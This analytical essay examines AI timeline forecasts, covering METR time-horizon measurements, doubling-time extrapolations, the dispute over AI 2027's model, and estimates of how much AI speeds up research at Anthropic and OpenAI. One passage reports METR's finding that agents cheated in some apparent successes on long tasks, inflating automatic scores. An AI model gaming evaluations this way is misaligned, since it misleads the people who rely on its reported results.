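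The compute row has become hard to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) guesses that by early 2026 no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025, but cannot rule one out. AI kept improving anyway. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

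Even if the whole sum is right, it doesn't include the number of orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner relies on his comparison to schoolchildren to estimate that distance. But a teenager who can solve a hard physics problem can usually also remember last week's work and notice when a plan has gone wrong, because these abilities develop together in people. GPT-4 could solve many of the problems but had very little of the other abilities.

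At one order of magnitude a year, each extra order that powerful AI requires delays it by a year. It would arrive in 2027 if it is four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, and in 2030 if it is seven. Two earlier jumps between chatbots aren't enough to tell which is right. Aschenbrenner expects "unhobbling" to supply the missing abilities, such as using a computer and working for days on one project, but he can't convert it into orders of magnitude to add to the total.

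He can point to a good record. Every large increase in effective compute since GPT-2 brought skills that the previous model lacked, and people who predicted that a particular skill would stay out of reach were mostly wrong. That is a reason to expect more skills from more compute, but not to expect all of a researcher's skills by a given year. The AI Futures Project writes that most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how much ability a given amount of compute produces, so it tracks ability directly.

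### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a couple of years, because early models score zero and later models get nearly full marks. METR avoided this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes two of the three task sets that METR combined. One has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The other, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks and recorded which ones each model completed.

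A model usually succeeds on nearly all the short tasks and fails on most of the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to these results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *T* is

*p*(*T*) = 1 / [1 + (*T*/*H*)^*b*].

Here *H* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *T* equals *H*. The number *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *H* divided by 4^(1/*b*).

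GPT-5's time horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original values of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a *b* of about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of only about 30 seconds.

The last figure is not very reliable, since it extends the curve to a success rate that METR doesn't report. But it shows why the psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and complains that there is no data at 95% or 99%. A 50% success rate can be good enough for a company that can easily spot the failures and try again. Otherwise, an agent that finishes half its eight-hour tasks may not save any time. Forecasters who care about full automation therefore tend to use the 80% horizon.

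A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, either, or mean that the model can do half of all jobs of that length. Almost all the tasks involve software, and METR chose ones that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences from ordinary work, most of which METR itself had pointed out. The model doesn't have to compete with or consult other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin's harsher criticism is that METR timed the tasks using a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles, which he argues makes the scale itself doubtful.

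A consistent timing error would affect the trend less than he suggests. If every measured time were double the true time, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The error would still make the level of the horizons wrong, and a forecast needs both the level and the trend. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend as well, and the longest tasks are the ones METR can time least often.

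### The readings so far

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons for the first four models below. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal doesn't state the success rate, so the table assumes METR's usual 50%. It also assumes a 40-hour week. The last column shows the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

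| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 4.0 months |

Progress was clearly faster after 2024 than before, but it is much less clear whether it has kept accelerating since. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few that could set an upper limit. If GPT-5's horizon is held at three hours, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's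 horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours when METR revised its suite.

METR needed longer tasks and added some in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months, which fits either a steady trend or a slightly accelerating one. By this estimate, Astra is also well short of the 160 hours that Greenblatt's schedule implied for June 2026, although a company may have a better unreleased model.

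The update also included open-ended tasks, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the same split earlier in the year. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as recreating a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment. METR also found that agents had cheated in some of their apparent successes on long tasks, so automatic scores can be too high if no one reads what the agents did.

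### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start. Take 3.1 hours as the 80% horizon in May 2026. (The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique from November 2026, puts Claude Mythos Preview a little higher, at 4 hours.) A working year of 2,000 hours is 645 times as long, which is 9.3 doublings. At four months each, they take about 37 months and end in June 2029.

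Now let each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. In general, if each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, *N* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*^*N*) / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *N* = 9.3, the total is 25 months, a year less than before. But as *N* grows without limit, *r*^*N* shrinks to nothing and the total approaches *d*/(1 − *r*), which here is 40 months. An infinite number of doublings fits into 40 months. The curve can also be written as

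*H*(*t*) = 3.1 hours / (1 − *t*/40)^6.6,

and the denominator is zero when *t* is 40. So the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, only 15 months after it reaches one working year.

The date depends on how long a task AI must be able to do, and estimates of that length vary widely. AI 2027 set the requirement at a little over a year. Kokotajlo later raised his estimate to three years, then cut it to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI able to do multi-week research engineering tasks would already be close to speeding up AI research, since people could break longer projects into pieces of that size. The table shows the dates for each of these lengths, starting from 3.1 hours in mid-May 2026.

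| 80% horizon required | Constant 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | April 2028 | November 2027 | September 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | June 2028 | February 2028 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | January 2030 | August 2028 | March 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | September 2029 | August 2028 |

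No date in the one-year row falls in 2027, even with the 15% that AI 2027 used for its story. An unreleased model a few months ahead of the public ones could move the earliest date in that row to late 2027. Both accelerating curves meet Todd's lower requirement in time, but his claim is also weaker because those AIs would still have human managers.

The November reading brings the dates forward somewhat. If Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as the values for Claude Mythos Preview suggest, then the 80% horizon was about 10 hours in September. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach a working year in December 2028. The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the starting point. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Over 9.3 doublings, Kokotajlo's cut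 makes the date 14 months earlier.

### The dispute over AI 2027's model

The timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 ran many simulations, each with its own starting horizon, doubling time and requirement for a superhuman coder. In a large share of them, each doubling took less time than the last, as in the second curve above. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal mainly criticized this kind of curve. He objected that the forecast gave little justification for it from theory or past data, and that once a simulation used it, the data hardly affected the result.

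The formula shows what he meant. Suppose the 80% horizon in May 2026 had been one second instead of 3.1 hours, or about 11,000 times shorter. With a constant doubling time, this would delay the working-year horizon by more than four years. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, reaching it would take 36 months instead of 25, a delay of less than a year. The time to infinity on that curve is 40 months from any starting point, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of *r*.

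Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the possibility that doubling times will shorten. One argument is that the skills needed for long tasks overlap. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a new ability, while a worker who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year one. Also, if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon on this scale is infinite. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have to shorten at some point.

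That second argument is better than it first looks, but it doesn't show when the curve bends. The bend could begin at a horizon of ten hours or ten years. No sensible person would choose 10% for a model that could only manage one-second tasks, so titotal's extreme case doesn't refute a curve intended for today's models. It does show that the conclusion depends almost entirely on what a person believes about future doublings. The measurements so far can't settle that, because doubling times of 6.3, 3.7, 3.0 and 4.0 months fit a steepening curve and a single change of pace in 2024 about equally well.

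An error in the time-horizon graph that the AI Futures Project first shared made this argument harder to follow. The curve on the graph was steeper than a central run of the project's own model. In August 2025, in the discussion under tdo's post, a reader noted that the superexponential line on the AI 2027 graph reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The reader took this as strong evidence against the model, but it was evidence against the line on the graph. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the published line but 1.04 times the pace of the central run.

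That run was easier to match early on, because it steepens later. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The estimate for Astra is 10 hours, a twelfth of that, with only the last months of the year left. Even allowing for the noise and for better models inside the companies, the horizon seems to be following a path closer to the steady exponential.

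### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

All of these curves describe benchmark tasks. In 2026 OpenAI also began to publish how often its agents succeed on tasks its own researchers give them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the September post, in which OpenAI sorted its agents' work by research phase and found that researchers were giving them longer and more complex tasks but rarely high-level planning. A Ukrainian news report, Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, adds that over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

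OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often its agents succeed at the company's own work without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Astra succeeds about half the time on week-long tasks on METR's scale, while OpenAI's agents do slightly worse than that on the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks.

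Naam estimates from these data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gets about 9 minutes for Google from a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. He then estimates the horizons METR's benchmark would give, using the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. The horizons estimated from the index are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google, and the original AI 2027 projection is more than 100 times too high.

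Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of tasks is an easy way to roughly check his figure for OpenAI. The fit treats tasks in the first group as 2.8 hours long and those in the second as 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
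| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence, since his figure includes corrections and this estimate doesn't. If one task in ten was impossible as the researchers gave it, the October horizon would be 26 minutes, which is still well under an hour.

Naam argues that the gap between the forecasts and the real-world horizon is widening because the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly. At 80% success, these figures support his claim, with a doubling time of about a year and a half. At 50%, the doubling time is five months, which is close to METR's. If these trends continued, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030 at 50% success and in the mid-2040s at 80%. Seven months of data can't support either date, and both of the 80% values lie well outside the range of the published figures. But the agents improved a lot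 on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones, so their progress can look fast or slow depending on which success rate a critic or forecaster picks.

### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Naam accepts that a researcher who has worked on the same code for a year could be up to ten times faster. That would leave factors of about 3 and 4, or roughly two doublings, which would take about eight months on the benchmark trend. Without this adjustment, the gap is five doublings, which would take about 20 months.

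Forecasters may not need to add even the eight months. AI 2027 took into account that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, as Naam acknowledges, and set its requirements on METR's scale. One reason to require a one-year horizon, when few programming tasks last that long, is to leave room for the messiness of real work. Anyone who adds Naam's gap to that requirement may be counting the same problem twice. His claim that the gap is growing is a stronger objection, because a growing gap would eventually exceed a fixed allowance.

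The company data is also hard to interpret because researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. The success rate understates progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. The task lengths are also estimates of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR timed people.

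Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Selection by OpenAI's researchers can't explain this result. Models could be improving steadily just below that standard without the result showing it, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that slow human testers alone explain the gap.

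METR's own results suggest the most natural explanation for what remains. Training and benchmarks both work best where a program can check the answer, so benchmark scores rise as training improves. Supporters of short timelines expect these gains to spread to work that is harder to check, while Marcus expects them to stay mostly in coding and mathematics.

Even if Marcus is right, the first premise might still hold, because it only requires AI to automate coding. METR's failed evaluation designs are mainly a problem for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to decide what is worth doing. However, OpenAI's figures by type of work show that coding inside an AI company isn't a single, checkable skill either. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished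 models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An Automated Coder would have to do even the coding tasks with the 25% success rate well enough for a company to give up its engineers.

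## Does AI speed up AI research

The first premise is that AI automates the coding in AI research, and the second is that AI this good at coding also speeds up the research as a whole. In October 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with AI, while METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their old pace. Both figures could be right, because a 12-fold gain in staff productivity need not make AI advance 12 times as fast.

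### Four kinds of speed-up

The speed-up on one task, such as writing a set of tests for a program, is how many times faster a person finishes it with AI. Coding uplift is the same factor for all of a software engineer's coding. The uplift of research labour also covers the rest of a researcher's work, including meetings and choosing experiments. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which all this help speeds up AI progress.

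Research labour is the hardest of these to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same strict test as Greenblatt's schedule, counting a speed-up as fourfold only if it is worth as much to the company as staff who did everything four times as fast without AI.

A hypothetical research project takes ten working days. The researcher spends four days coding, including one on tests, three choosing the experiment and interpreting the results, and three waiting for chips to run the experiment. With AI, the tests take a tenth of a day and all the coding, tests included, takes two days.

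| What is measured | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 1 day | 0.1 days | 10 |
| All coding | 4 days | 2 days | 2 |
| All the researcher's work | 7 days | 5 days | 1.4 |
| The project, including the wait for chips | 10 days | 8 days | 1.25 |
| AI progress | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The last row assumes that half of AI progress comes from additional chips, as AI 2027 estimates, and that the chip supply grows at the same rate however fast researchers work. Only the other half speeds up by a factor of 1.25, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.13. An engineer at this company could truthfully report a tenfold speed-up even though AI progress was only about an eighth faster.

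The project row follows Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole goes

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast. Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 2, which gives 1.25. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, six days would remain and the project would go only 1.67 times as fast.

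Real researchers start another project while an experiment runs. But if everyone finishes their code sooner and sends more experiments to the same chips, the queue gets longer. Faster coding can also reduce the chip time needed, since researchers with time to spare can make an experiment run more efficiently or try the idea on a small model first. So the fixed wait in the example could be too short or too long.

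Forecasters often allow for these adjustments with a smoother rule, in which progress rises with a power of labour productivity. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress about 1.2 times. That pair of numbers fits

progress = (labour productivity)^0.39.

By this rule, researchers who are four times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast. Todd reports that Anthropic itself estimates that a fourfold productivity gain less than doubles the pace of progress. Unlike the power rule, Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on the speed-up from faster labour. The two give similar answers for today's speed-ups but very different ones for a company with almost unlimited AI labour.

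### Trials and staff surveys

METR measured how AI affected the speed of individual tasks in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

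AI made these developers about 0.84 times as fast, but they thought it had made them 1.25 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Their overestimate is still relevant, but the measured slowdown is dated because it concerned models that are now very old. These developers also knew their code intimately, so they were the people an assistant could help least.

METR's follow-up in February 2026 found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. A developer who thinks AI doubles their speed has little reason to join a study that takes it away for some of their tasks. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to recruit the people who gain most from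 them. Trials still need some tasks to be done without AI, because that comparison makes them more trustworthy than surveys.

Anthropic has mostly measured how much AI speeds up its work by asking its staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers, held in-depth interviews with 53 people and studied how staff used its coding tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that engineers could fully hand over up to 20% of their work, mainly the tedious parts. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* adds that 27% of the work done with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Counting such tasks in full overstates the gain, because building a tool in an afternoon doesn't save the company a week if the tool wasn't worth a week of an engineer's time.

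The self-reported gains then grew quickly. In February 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 from Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. Of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. None had made either judgment about Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

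In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR wrote that the sample was too small, the framing poor and the answer options too coarse for the results to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The same faults make the survey equally weak evidence that the models are close to automating research.

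Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. His own low-confidence guess, as Redwood Research reported it, was 1.55 times for all research labour and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, well above his guess. But there is no reason to expect the same factor. Anthropic's staff use AI far more than those developers did, which could make their estimates more accurate, but they also work for the company that sells it, which could bias them.

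The October figure of 12 came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's improvement is not the same as the company's.

### Lines of code and the automation index

Records of what people produce don't rely on memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

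Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research labour. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as one written before 2025, and found that every standard economic model he tried put the uplift from coding agents above 2. A simplified version shows why the answer is so far below 8. Suppose that a researcher's output is

(code)^*a* × (other work)^(1 − *a*),

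where *a* is the share of time spent coding. If AI multiplies the code by eight and leaves other work alone, output rises by 8^*a*. That is 2 when the researcher codes for a third of the time and 2.8 for half of it. Code becomes cheap, so people write more of it, and each extra line is worth less.

A sceptic would attack the assumption about quality. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real rise in code is fourfold, and the gain falls to 1.6 for someone who spends a third of their time coding. Kwa writes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude has checked his mathematics but no other person has.

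In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overestimate how much of a project another version of itself led, and the ratings might drift as newer models take over the rating.

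The index is more useful for tracking the change in who does the work than for measuring speed, even if it is perfectly accurate. If people spent no time on 26% of the work and got no help with the rest, they would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude helps with much of what it doesn't lead. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Todd extends the index's trend to Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with something plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. His projection is based on a few months of the models' own ratings.

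### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures directly measures the speed of AI progress, which METR's November assessment tried to do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's description of the visit, which Mowshowitz quotes, says they had access to information on benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff, but the agreed questions excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

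Their main measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added newer unreleased models to the data.

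METR also tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 1.72, which is one way to get the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

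| Estimate | Total acceleration | Part due to AI, if 80% of the extra pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across METR's analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest across METR's analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The 80% figure is very uncertain and could change if the total does. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

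METR had reason to expect no acceleration, since new ideas get harder to find and even a steady pace of progress usually takes more and more researchers and chips. For progress to double, something must have grown much faster than before, and METR is confident that training compute did not. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having caused a doubling. METR says its own researchers continued to disagree, though most of the team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks.

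The estimate of 1.7 is hard to explain if AI helps only with code. In the ten-day project above, even instant coding would speed up AI progress by a factor of no more than 1.33. Either coding takes up much more than 40% of Anthropic's research, or AI also helps people choose and run experiments, or 1.7 is too high. A speedup of 1.7 requires research labour to be about four times as productive, by Todd's power rule. That is only a third of what the staff reported in October, but well above what Greenblatt and Todd believed in the spring.

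### Who can check the estimate

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long, so the public can see the AECI result but little of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it has several plausible interpretations.

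Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Other critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic can end that access at any time, which might make METR reluctant to embarrass the company. However, METR's main finding was not one that Anthropic had been advertising.

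In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

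The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be, or Anthropic must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than more compute or other inputs.

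Anthropic said in its IPO filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material. METR's range for the true acceleration starts at 1.3, so nobody can establish from the public evidence that she is right. The second condition, a plausible link to AI, is much easier to satisfy.

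Anthropic has incentives both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its research. Crossing the threshold commits it to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own development, but investors might like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a separate report from Anthropic on the speed of its progress, including where it stands against the policy. That report could make the acceleration easier to check if it included the data behind the index, but another estimate alone would add much less.

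### Catching up, hiring and other explanations

Anthropic's models may have improved quickly because the company was behind. Todd raised this possibility in the spring, when Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two. Anthropic had been lagging on that index, so it could adopt methods its rivals had already shown to work. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast by comparison. METR's figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies, as one would expect if part of the acceleration were catching up.

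But a company can't keep catching up forever. Including Anthropic's unreleased models, which are better than its public ones, raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR did not have similar access to the other companies, so a comparison with their public models could miss recent progress there. For judging whether the whole field had visibly sped up, 1.4 is probably the better guide, while 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic.

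Another possibility is that progress jumped only once. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that the model was about five times larger. A company that does one unusually large training run gets some future progress early and then slows down again. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read this way, with a jump at Mythos Preview and the old rate of progress before and after it. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. But there are only three of them, and they come within about four months of one another, so the evidence for the faster trend is still weak.

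Rising inputs could also explain part of the gain, and training compute is only one of them. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more chips for experiments or pay for more training data. If these inputs grew faster than before, progress could speed up with no help from AI. METR's confident statement about compute covers only training runs, so it doesn't rule out this explanation by itself. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, a trove of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

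This works well for ruling out a breakthrough or a single purchase of data as the cause, since their effects should fade. It works less well for inputs that keep growing, because a company that hires faster every quarter could sustain its acceleration as long as its money lasted. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and computing figures and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation, which requires the growth of each input before and after October 2025 and an estimate of how much each contributes to progress.

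Some of the uncertainty comes from the index itself. It consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where models have improved fastest, so it may overstate how much AI in general has accelerated. But METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. A steeper line means faster progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down, which no benchmark can guarantee.

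Mowshowitz thinks that people were too surprised by the report, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. He has a point about the direction of the effect, because several separate lines of evidence now suggest that AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The sceptics' estimates from spring 2026 also put the factor above 1. The disagreement is about its size, which is also what the hidden evidence concerns.

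### From coding uplift to an Automated Coder

Coding uplift also offers a way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland and colleagues now prefer it to METR's time horizons, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They are less unsure of the coding uplift that it corresponds to. Their simple model has three parameters, and these are Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026:

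- coding uplift at the time, 2;
- the doubling time of uplift minus 1, 5 months;
- the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, 20.

The model uses uplift minus 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles what AI adds, even though the engineer is only 9% faster. If *U*₀ is the uplift at the start, *U* the uplift required and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

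*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)].

With Kokotajlo's numbers, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

His starting value was a compromise: he treated the 1.04 from METR's follow-up trial as something like a lower bound and gave some weight to both the fourfold figure from Anthropic's April survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all research labour. He first estimated the doubling time from the surveys, in which reported coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He raised it to five months, partly out of deference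 to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

The full AI Futures Model gives a required uplift of 32 in its median case. The authors lowered this to 20 because that model doesn't allow for companies using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The results below change one parameter and keep the other two at Kokotajlo's values.

| Parameter changed | New value | Doublings | Automated Coder |
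|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 | 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift in August 2026 | 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift in August 2026 | 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
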